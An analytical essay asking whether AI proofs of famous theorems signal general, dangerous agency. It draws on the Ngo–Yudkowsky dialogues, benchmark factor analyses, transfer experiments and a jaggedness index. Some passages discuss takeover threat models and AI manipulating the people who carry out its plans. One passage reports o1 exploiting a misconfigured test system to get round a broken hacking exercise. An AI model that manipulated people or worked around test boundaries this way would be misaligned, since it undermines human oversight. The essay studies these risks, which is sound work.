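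Natural selection never rewarded anyone for proving theorems, so any evolved species that proves them must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes. The fact that humans do so is therefore less informative about minds in general than it seems, though it does show that at least one kind of mind works this way. These abilities might also have run out early, leaving humans unable to get much beyond counting. Humans in fact got as far as the Riemann hypothesis, which is some evidence that the abilities are very reusable, but it isn't much evidence that a system trained directly on mathematics would acquire the same ones.

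Ngo gave two reasons to think that hard science might not require a dangerous general problem-solver. First, the human genome carries hardly any of what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world again, which favours brains that can learn almost anything. A neural network keeps what it learned in training, so it is under less pressure to be that general. Second, our ancestors had to survive all day in a hostile world, whereas an AI system can spend its whole training on mathematics. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but thought people would overestimate how far they could push an AI's scientific ability without it gaining the other abilities too.

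Ignorance can also mislead in the other direction. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. So we can't infer from our ignorance of two abilities whether they are linked or separate.

In his written case, Ngo also argues that human and chimpanzee brains are too similar, and split too recently, for humans to have evolved a fundamentally new way of thinking. He thinks a range of small adaptations and a rich culture directed an existing intelligence towards useful skills. If he is right, a system can be fairly intelligent in general and still be poor at skills its training didn't target. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, doubted the comparison because she thought predicting the world and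 influencing it might have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science do. Ngo answered that even if she was right, her point would not be enough to support a position as strong as Yudkowsky's.

In a later session with Yudkowsky, Ngo raised a complaint about method that underlay these disputes. He said that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction and had done so before. In 2008 Yudkowsky had emphasised AI systems that improve themselves, but the large advances of the following years came from more computing power and better training instead. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about a later stage and that something more boring had happened first. Ngo thought that anyone who had known in 2008 that such a surprise was coming should have put less weight on self-improvement, and that another surprise could likewise weaken the argument about search.

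Ngo then asked which successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky answered that it could be tested on only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and that people dismiss most of its predictions as common sense. It predicts, for instance, that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. He also predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, the network will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are, and divide its limited resources between competing plans accordingly.

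Researchers can test this on present systems, which they couldn't do in 2021, but they would need to interpret a positive result carefully. A system might divide its effort sensibly between two lemmas but show no sign of doing so when booking a hotel. That result would fit Ngo's view at least as well as Yudkowsky's. After the debate, Ngo wrote that he had found the arguments about goal-directed planning less convincing than he expected, but that the debate had raised his estimate of the risk from AI by making him less optimistic about governments.

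### Whether the machinery reaches people

A program that plays Pac-Man perfectly is a good optimiser, but it is harmless because all it can do is eat dots and avoid ghosts. The premise that a strong search can steer the world therefore holds only if the search covers things that matter to people. It might be possible to confine a very strong search to a subject that doesn't involve people.

Yudkowsky accepted this for pure mathematics, which doesn't describe anything on Earth. He and Ngo identified three ways science is more dangerous. A computer can check a formal proof, but people usually have to understand and judge a scientific result, so a system can also score well by influencing the judges. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model that world. Finally, a scientist usually has to design experiments, which is already a search for a plan with particular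 effects in the world, because the scientist must find an arrangement of physical things whose consequences will distinguish one hypothesis from another.

Yudkowsky thought a system that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run might be more dangerous than one that does mathematics, but less dangerous than one that does its own experiments. Ngo saw causal impact as a gradual scale, on which a scientist needs far less than a chief executive. Yudkowsky thought the amount of impact mattered less than the facilities needed to have any at all. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would demand almost as much of them as asking for a hundred million.

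The Pac-Man defence is hard to apply to present AI systems. A Pac-Man program contains nothing about people, whereas a language model learns from novels, negotiation manuals and accounts of fraud during pretraining. Developers can restrict such a model to proving theorems, but it keeps most of its knowledge. They could instead train a system only on formal proofs, and the defence would be much stronger for that system.

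Ngo also tried to separate solving problems from pursuing goals. He imagined a planner that takes in a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. It reasons about consequences, but it doesn't choose its outputs to bring anything about. Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent design and might be noticeably safer. But he thought it would take about one line of code to turn the planner into an agent. Even without any internal change, he said, the planner would produce dangerous plans if someone described the real world to it as its hypothetical situation.

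A system can reliably produce an outcome without representing it. Rainwater reaches the sea across many kinds of terrain, and if a landslide blocks one valley, it usually flows by another route, but nothing in the river represents or prefers the sea. A ship's pilot also reaches the sea by various routes, but does so by comparing them and picking one. An observer who recorded only arrivals might struggle to tell the two apart. The observer would need to know how each one works to predict where it would go if the sea were somewhere else.

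Yudkowsky thinks the distinction matters less than it seems. He imagines a time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind, but he argues that it would be as deadly as an intelligent agent with the same aim, because the danger comes from the strength of the search. That seems right about the time machine, which works on any target in any setting, but real systems have limits that depend on their mechanism. A theorem-prover might reliably find proofs by methods that depend on having a proof checker, and so be useless for planning a coup. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that anything that reliably hits a wide range of difficult targets must represent outcomes and choose between them in a general way. That may be true, but nobody in the debate proved it.

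Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its thought on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be enough to kill everyone involved if the system was designing molecular machines. He seems to concede that the proportions could vary with training, so the dispute becomes how small a proportion would be safe.

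### The Riemann hypothesis and nanomachinery

Yudkowsky made an exception to his argument. In the first dialogue, he said that a system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would memorise huge numbers of shallow patterns and search very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but his theory didn't rule it out. Later that month, commenting on Ngo's written case, he said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with the idea that something might design "nanomachinery that can be built by factories built by proteins" before then.

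Living cells already use proteins as tiny machines. In the second task, as Yudkowsky describes it, an engineer designs proteins that assemble into a factory, which builds smaller or tougher machines that biology never produced. He thinks a system that could do this would be able to transform or destroy the world.

He gave several reasons for treating the two tasks differently:

- A formal proof needs no model of the physical world, whereas nanomachinery has to work among all the complicated details of that world.
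- A prover can get its direction from a simple outer program, like the one that guided DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, which tells it where to search next. The outer program doesn't need to be able to reflect on itself.
- Nobody has to understand a proof for a computer to accept it.
- Designing a factory involves many different subproblems, and training is more likely to find one set of abilities that works for all of them than a separate trick for each. Those abilities would then tend to work on people too.

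Ngo asked how designing nanomachinery differs from protein folding, which a narrow system had already solved. Yudkowsky thought the answer might matter a great deal, because if the two tasks demanded the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps build nanomachinery safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He didn't believe the tasks were alike in that way. Predicting the shape of a given protein is a single well-defined problem, but an engineer designing nanomachinery has to decide which proteins to make and foresee how thousands of parts will interact and what will go wrong.

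Yudkowsky thinks that narrow systems have a reasonable chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis and almost none of designing a protein-built factory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a general system has a 1% chance of designing the factory by some date and a narrow one has a 0.001% chance. Success would then multiply the odds that the system is general by 1,000, which is the likelihood ratio. Proving a theorem might multiply those odds by only 1.5, because the two chances are much closer. Someone can therefore believe that hard science requires a general problem-solver and still not be alarmed by a famous proof.

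The mathematics of 2026 does little to settle the dispute. Ngo forecast results like the Navier–Stokes proof in September and the Riemann proof in November, and Yudkowsky allowed for them. If Ngo's view implied a 90% chance of such proofs arriving before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky's implied 60%, the proofs would favour Ngo's view by a factor of only 1.5. They are good reason to reject the claim that no AI could prove a great theorem without being able to take over the world, but Yudkowsky didn't make that claim. The proofs also don't confirm Ngo's larger forecast, which covered many types of scientific research. The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September is closer to what he had in mind, but the dispute over prior work makes it a poor test.

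The systems that found the proofs also differ from the one in Yudkowsky's exception, a mind that learned mathematics through self-play and knew little else. OpenAI and Anthropic used large language models, and much of these models' breadth probably came from pretraining, before any special training in mathematics. Yudkowsky could argue that such breadth is to be expected if different abilities rely on shared machinery. His argument would be stronger with evidence that learning mathematics improves unrelated abilities, which a proof can't provide.

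Yudkowsky also expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, as he said in the session on abstractions. That forecast failed, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. He had earlier said that regulators would probably hold the cars back while AI advanced quickly, and had acknowledged that a limited AI might learn to drive first. His mistake was therefore mostly about timing, though driving also adds a difficult task in the physical world to Ngo's list.

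A better test would be whether developers can build a system that is far better than humans at molecular engineering but poor at understanding or manipulating people. If they did so without special effort, that would be strong evidence against the second premise. If they tried repeatedly and found that every system competent at engineering was also competent at manipulation, that would considerably support Yudkowsky's view.

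### Bounded services and long tasks

Two years before the dialogues, Eric Drexler, the engineer whose work in the 1980s made nanotechnology famous, argued that very capable AI need not be a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI development as the production of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might propose designs for a component, and a third might test those designs. The collection as a whole would have general ability, and it would include services for developing new services. Drexler points out that a translation system may need very broad knowledge of the world even though its only task is to translate.

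Drexler's model mainly challenges the inference from broad ability to a single dangerous planner. It allows for a great deal of hard science, because people or fixed procedures can divide a project into parts and decide what to do with the results. Ngo also put much of his hope in bounded tasks, and expected most of the danger to come from systems trained by open-ended reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said he could accept one reading of Ngo's proposal, but only because the tasks were bounded, and that human feedback contributed little or nothing. He doubted that bounded tasks would be enough to save the world from more reckless developers.

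A project built from separate AI services can also become less bounded when someone connects them. If a person reads each design and chooses the next experiment, the services may be safe but slow. A company in a hurry has a reason to give that job to another AI system, and the collection then begins to resemble the planner that Drexler wanted to avoid. His model doesn't make this inevitable, and it depends partly on what companies choose to do.

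Soares returned to the question in a 2023 essay about what he called long-horizon tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. People had asked why MIRI wasn't changing its mind, since language models showed so little sign of wanting anything. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, and that he regarded these as more or less the same fact. He reasoned that a long project runs into unforeseen obstacles, and a system can finish it only if it keeps finding ways back towards the target. Soares says that such a system behaves as if it wants the target, by which he implies nothing about feelings.

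This definition makes the claim almost trivially true for any task with unforeseen obstacles, but the claim leaves open how far the wanting extends. A system may pursue a proof persistently and have no further goal once the checker accepts it. The agents in the Navier–Stokes project also worked on a fixed problem, and people moved them when another line of work looked promising, so their success is an imperfect example of what Soares had in mind.

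Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI system to succeed at many difficult tasks also trains it to persist, and that the system will come to behave as if it wants things its developers never chose. One of their examples is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested on hacking exercises in 2024. In one exercise, a fault had prevented the target computer from starting, so the task was impossible as set. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target and had that copy reveal the secret text.

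This case is a good example of a system getting around an obstacle that its testers hadn't planned. But the model was still pursuing the goal it had been given, and the exercise was meant to involve hacking. The case would support the argument about science much better if the model's special training had been entirely in mathematics.

### New concepts as a stronger sign

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, takes the risk of general AI seriously but doubts that solving posed problems shows much about general intelligence. He thinks some parts of a subject are "algebraic", by which he seems to mean that a solver can make a lot of progress by working through the consequences of existing ideas. He expects AI systems to make large gains in these areas, but considers such gains only a weak and very fuzzy sign of general intelligence. He would count creating new mathematical concepts as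 a fairly strong sign, because a large part of that work isn't algebraic.

The history of algebra illustrates the difference between manipulating existing formulas and inventing a new concept. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve equations of the fifth degree, as the quadratic formula does for the second. In the early 1830s Évariste Galois explained which equations have such solutions by studying how their roots can change places, and his work helped to create the concept of a group. Mathematicians now use groups throughout their subject, and physicists and chemists use them too. A solver that only manipulated the existing formulas might never have found a reason to invent groups.

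In 2026 a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had changed his mind now that AI systems had solved open problems, including Erdős problems 205 and 1051. He answered that the results had changed his mind very little, or were hard to evaluate, and acknowledged that he hadn't examined them. He objected to treating "doing mathematical research" as one ability, and compared it to programming, which includes both adjusting a button on a web page and inventing a new algorithm. A system that can do some tasks in a category may be far from able to do the hardest ones. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take many new concepts directly from the models' reasoning and build further theory on them. Even then, he thought, some interesting concepts might just be easier to find than he had supposed.

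His criterion concerns the kind of work a system has done, so a company can't meet it just by solving a more famous problem. But it is slow to apply, because mathematicians may need years to decide whether a concept is worth keeping, and they have had only a few months with the proofs of 2026. Failing to meet it would also show little about a system's competence, because most professional mathematicians never introduce a concept that others adopt.

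## Whether abilities rise together

Yudkowsky expects that an AI system good enough at science will also be good at many other things. Developers and independent testers have published scores for hundreds of models, which provide a good deal of evidence about which abilities rise together. People who cite this evidence often confuse three claims: that models that score high on one test also score high on others, that training a model in one skill improves its other skills, and that a single model's abilities are all at about the same level.

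At many schools, pupils who are good at French also tend to be good at history. It doesn't follow that extra French lessons would raise history marks, or that the pupil who is top in both can play the violin. A researcher could establish the link between French and history by comparing the marks of a few hundred pupils. To find out whether French lessons help with history, she would have to give the lessons to some pupils and not to others. To find out whether one pupil is equally good at everything, she would have to test that pupil in everything and decide what standard on the violin matches a given mark in French.

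### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is a statistical method for describing how scores on different tests go together. It began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He proposed that each score depends partly on a general factor and partly on something specific to the test. For AI models, the equation is

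z = λF + e

Here z is a model's score on a test, in standard deviations above or below the average of all the models. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.) F is the model's level on the general factor, also in standard deviations from the average, and is the same for every test. Each test has a loading, λ, which is the same for every model and measures how strongly scores on that test depend on the general factor. The remainder, e, is specific to that model on that test, and includes luck. For example, a model with F = 2 and e = −0.3 on a test with λ = 0.9 scores 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.5.

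If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the general factor accounts for, here 81% and 64%. Researchers can't observe the general factor, so they work backwards from the correlations to find loadings that would produce them. Sometimes they need more than one factor. For example, if two coding tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on the general factor imply, researchers can add a second factor for coding.

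### The general factor in models' scores

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that gives many developers' models the same tests. The 6 July 2026 snapshot covered 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks that had enough scores. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls "economic", imitate paid work or require many steps with software tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

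Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the twelve scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, equivalent to the variance of 9.53 tests. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely capture the variance of more than 1.79 tests. The second component captured the equivalent of 0.91 tests, which is less than random data can produce, so by this standard the scores have only one factor.

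Other researchers have found much the same in other groups of models. According to Zhu, Ilić and Gignac (2024) gave twelve tests to 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, and Kearns (2026) found that one factor explained 72% of the shared variance among tests on a leaderboard of open models. The number of further factors is less certain, because it depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. One group found three factors in 29 models, and another found eight in 60.

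Zhu also held back one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained about 77% of the variance, and a version with three factors explained about 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, and using two, four or five factors also beat the average. Several factors worked better than a single number with linear methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The scores therefore seem to contain some information about particular strengths that an overall average loses, although models differ mostly in overall level.

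Researchers can also assume a single dimension from the start. Ho and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. But the index would give each model a single number even if models had several separate abilities, so it can't be evidence that they have one general ability, and two models with the same number could have quite different strengths.

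### Why the scores go together

Expensive hotels tend to have both better beds and better breakfasts than cheap ones, because a hotel with more money spends more on everything. Someone who scored a few hundred hotels would therefore find a strong general factor. But if the owner of a cheap hotel bought new mattresses, the breakfasts would not improve.

AI models may be like this, because a newer model is usually trained with more computing power and more data of every kind, including mathematics, code, legal documents and conversation. Its scores would rise on all the tests even if learning mathematics didn't make it any better at law. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (an R² of 0.505). Ilić and Gignac similarly found a correlation of about 0.6 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters.

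Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 96 configurations. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true fall could be large or zero. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

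A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, so differences in model size don't fully explain why scores rise together. Part of the remaining correlation could come from mechanisms that different abilities share. But models of the same size can also differ in the quality of their data and the skill of their developers, which would affect many abilities at once.

Even if something inside the models makes their scores rise together, it needn't be a single general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without one. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that each test draws on a large sample of them. Any two tests would then share some of these abilities, so scores on them would be correlated. A language model could work like this if, say, its mathematics and its legal reasoning both relied on keeping track of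 definitions but had little else in common. Training it to find clever geometric constructions would then do little to improve its legal reasoning.

The choice of tests also limits what a correlation can show. People design benchmarks to run cheaply on hundreds of models, which favours tasks that a model can do on a computer and a grader can mark quickly. We can't infer from a high correlation among such tests whether the same models would be good at calming a furious guest or noticing that a pipe is about to burst.

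### Whether training in mathematics improves other abilities

A more direct way to look for shared machinery is to train one model in one subject and see what else changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compares more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models they were built from. It uses three groups of tests. The first covers mathematics. The second covers other subjects that require reasoning, such as coding, graduate-level science, planning and medical exams. The third covers tasks that require little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, following instructions and spotting invented facts.

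One index of transfer from mathematics to other tasks is the average relative gain on a group of tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its scores on other reasoning tests rise by 10%, the index for those tests is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks while it got better at mathematics.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most of the models failed to transfer their gains, but their detailed results are more mixed. Of the 15 models for which they list indices, 14 improved on the other reasoning tests. Nine of the 15 had an index between 10 and 34 on those tests, meaning they improved much less there than in mathematics. Two had an index above 100, but their training had also included subjects such as chemistry and business. Transfer failed most clearly on tasks that require little reasoning,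 where ten of the 15 models got worse.

These models differ in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it learned to imitate worked solutions, in this case from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever its own final answer was correct. The average scores, in per cent, were:

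| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning copy's average for other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone seems to have improved nearly everything, but this is weaker evidence for shared machinery than it appears, because about two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test. The score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. It was multiple choice, and most people would score above 10.7% by guessing. The original model probably failed to give its answers in the form the marking software expected, and almost any training in answering questions would have helped with that. On medical exams,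 where the original model already scored 37.6%, the gain was only 2.6 points.

The same doubt applies to the damage from supervised fine-tuning. The supervised copy's score for spotting invented facts fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which looks more like a failure to answer in the right form than a loss of knowledge. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email. Compared with the original model, the supervised copy had unusual word choices in 158 places, while the reinforcement-learning copy had them in 14. Many of the supervised copy's unusual choices were words like "Wait" and "Hmm" that belong in a long calculation.

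Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. A model that learns from its own attempts mostly strengthens abilities it already had, whereas a model that imitates another also has to take on that model's habits. In a 2026 revision of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they conclude that a model's gains transfer because it learns from its own output, whether the feedback comes from rewards or from supervised training.

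Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results for reinforcement learning in *Breaking Barriers*. They tested 18 models before and after it on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in subjects the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. One model trained on code gained about 30 points in code and lost about 23 elsewhere. Most of the 18 could already follow instructions before reinforcement learning, so they had less to gain from learning how to answer a question. That may be one reason the results were worse than in the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues.

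Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training in mathematics improved coding, and training in coding improved mathematics, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training in knowledge-heavy subjects improved both mathematics and coding. If this pattern holds for larger models, a developer who wants a model to be good at both mathematics and law will probably need to train it in more than mathematics.

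Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, studied six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one area at a time, then tested them in all six. Training in mathematics, code or science raised scores in the other two. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose very little unless the model had trained on problems of that kind.

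Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining. Reinforcement learning in any of these areas might then bring out what the models already know, whereas they would have to learn logic puzzles more or less from scratch. The researchers didn't vary the pretraining, so this is a hypothesis. MBZUAI's own account of the work, *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), describes reasoning as a collection of skills tied to particular subjects, rather than one ability that carries over.

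Their comparison with other developers' models gives an extreme example. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school pupils. It scored 0.5% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues had trained in all six areas scored 34.9% on the AIME and 45.2% on the puzzles. Their model had practised zebra puzzles, so the comparison isn't a fair test of general reasoning, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's 0.5% may again be partly due to answers in the wrong form. Still, the mathematics scores didn't predict the puzzle scores, which were in the opposite order.

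Training on harder mathematics can even make a model worse at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics, and another mainly on hard problems. The second copy scored higher on the AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on a test of simple programming (73.1% against 82.3%). The decline was not general, since the second copy scored 3 points lower on one test about tables but 3.5 points higher on another. Still, a developer who aimed only for success on difficult mathematics could end up with a model that is less useful for programming.

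All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems could well give different results. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, stronger models learned useful general habits, such as backtracking when an approach fails, even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones only learned to write at greater length. Performance in other subjects also tended to fall at first and recover with further training, so researchers who stop early may underestimate transfer. However, the models became less safe as their reasoning improved. Backtracking is useful in almost any long task, so this is the most promising evidence for Yudkowsky's side, though planning a takeover requires much more than backtracking.

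Such an experiment is harder to run on a leading commercial model, because its developer has usually trained it in many subjects at once and an outsider can't remove the mathematics training to see what else gets worse. If such a model is good at both mathematics and law, that may be because it trained on both.

### How uneven a single model is

Even if models' scores rise together and training in one subject helps with others, a model can be much better at some things than at others. AI researchers call this jaggedness. The unevenness is relative to people. We would hardly call a model jagged for being better at addition than at proving theorems, because people are too. Moravec noticed a similar unevenness in the computers of the 1980s.

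Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. They work at Google DeepMind. For each task i, they compare the model's score x with the average μ and standard deviation σ of people's scores:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

The fraction is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. The rest of the formula clips extreme values: if C is 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without clipping, a task that people can barely do would dominate the result. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks:

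J = √[(1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

where z̄′ is their average. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has a J of 0, however good or bad it is.

The worked example uses two tasks. On the 2025 AIME, the people in the comparison averaged 6.24 points out of 15, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, for a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores average about 0.49 and each is about 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a J of 0.91.

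If people's scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.5, a typical person would have a J of about 0.4. Only about one person in 400 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about one in 15 would be as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation is invented, but judging how large the models' J values are requires some comparison like this, because individual people are uneven too.

Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later work. With two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-scores, so it can't show whether the model's abilities became more even overall. Gemini 3 Pro might have improved at visual puzzles and fallen further behind on a third task, such as remembering what a customer said an hour ago.

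Another possible explanation for the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within 2 points of the maximum on the AIME, so its successor had little room to improve there and a lot of room on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47. The index would therefore tend to fall as models improved, even if their mathematics was improving much faster than their other abilities. A harder mathematics test would avoid this problem for a while, but because of the clipping, once a system was 3 standard deviations above people, even solving a Millennium problem would not raise its score.

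The two human groups also differed, because pupils have to qualify for the AIME, while most people could attempt the puzzles. Most ordinary adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with them, its mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and its J would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

A full index would need a principled list of tasks. Morris and colleagues consider lists of mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, of practical skills such as writing and coding, and of the work people use models for. Theories of human intelligence offer a manageable ten to twenty broad abilities, but nobody knows how well tests of them predict a model's practical usefulness. Lists of practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European list has about 14,000 entries. Choosing which entries to keep would affect the answer, because a list with many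 kinds of mathematics and one kind of social skill would make a model that excels only at mathematics look fairly even across abilities.

The Gemini example also shows why a strong general factor doesn't rule out jaggedness. Both of the model's scores rose from one generation to the next, as a general factor predicts, yet the earlier model was far above average in one and below average in the other. Factor analysis can't detect this unevenness because it measures each score relative to the average of the models. If every model were bad at planning weddings, but newer ones were slightly better, wedding planning could still have a high loading on the general factor.

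### What a high mathematics score allows one to predict

Suppose a new model scores 2 standard deviations above the average model in mathematics, and an evaluator wants to predict its score on a test it hasn't taken. Zhu's benchmarks have no separate category for mathematics, but suppose the correlation between the two tests is 0.79, the average in his data. The best guess is then 0.79 × 2, or about 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, there is a 95% chance that the actual score is between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average. The evaluator can be confident that the model will be better than average, but not that it will be among the best.

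That calculation compares the new model with older ones, which it would probably beat anyway. A mathematics score is less useful for choosing between models released in the same month. If release date accounts for half the variance in each test, the correlation among models of the same age is (0.79 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.58. For a model 2 standard deviations above its contemporaries in mathematics, the best guess on the other test is about 1.2 standard deviations above them, with a 95% range from −0.4 to 2.8. The model has about an 8% chance of scoring below their average on that test.

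More tests would narrow the range. The average of eleven benchmarks predicted a held-out economic benchmark with a typical error of about 0.47 standard deviations, compared with about 0.61 for a single test that has a correlation of 0.79 with the one it predicts. But Zhu's eleven included the other economic benchmarks, so the error might be larger for an ability unlike any that existing tests measure.

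How a model got its mathematics score also matters, because the correlations come from models whose developers were mostly trying to improve many abilities at once. If a developer has just trained a model on many more hard mathematics problems, the evaluator should expect some improvement in code and science, and little or none in areas like law or logic puzzles. An evaluator who applied the usual correlation would overestimate the model, as they would have with Open-Reasoner-Zero on the zebra puzzles.

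None of these figures gives the chance that a model can do a job to a human standard, since a model can be better than nearly all other models at something and still be too bad at it to use. To estimate that chance, an evaluator needs results from people on the same task. Even with those results, predictions based on how abilities usually go together in people can be badly wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was 1.99 standard deviations above average in mathematics but about 1 below average on visual puzzles. If people's scores in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the mathematics score alone would have predicted a puzzle score about 1 standard deviation above average.

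## Whether solving set problems brings agency

A mathematics score shows how well a system solves problems that somebody else has set. Someone sitting an exam knows what each question requires and loses only a few minutes by trying a method that fails. A landlord who asks a builder to make a damp flat fit to live in gives him a very different kind of task. The goal is vague, because the landlord hasn't said whether he wants a repair that lasts thirty years or a coat of paint that hides the damp until the flat is let. Feedback is slow, because the damp may not come back until winter. Mistakes, such as knocking down a supporting wall, are also expensive to fix.

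A famous conjecture is much more like the exam question than the flat. Nobody knows the answer, but the statement is exact, a computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A system can therefore solve an extremely hard problem without some of the abilities the builder uses every day.

### The parts of agency

Pursuing a goal in a setting that nobody has fully specified takes at least six abilities, and an evaluator can test each of them more or less separately:

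- Finding out the goal. The builder has to learn which kind of repair the landlord wants. An evaluator can give an agent a vague request and someone to question, and check what it is aiming for before it acts.
- Planning. The builder has to stop the leak before he plasters. An evaluator can state the goal and all the rules, and see whether the agent puts the steps in a workable order.
- Learning the environment. The builder has to find out where the water gets in. An evaluator can put the agent in a setting with unfamiliar rules and count the actions it takes to work them out.
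- Recovering from error. If the new plaster stains, the builder has to accept that he misjudged the cause. An evaluator can supply a promising plan that fails halfway, and see whether the agent drops it.
- Persisting. The builder has to keep going when a supplier lets him down. An evaluator can make a task longer without making any single step harder.
- Staying within the assignment. The builder mustn't cut into the neighbour's wall, even if that is the quickest way to the pipe. An evaluator can leave a forbidden shortcut open and count how often the agent takes it.

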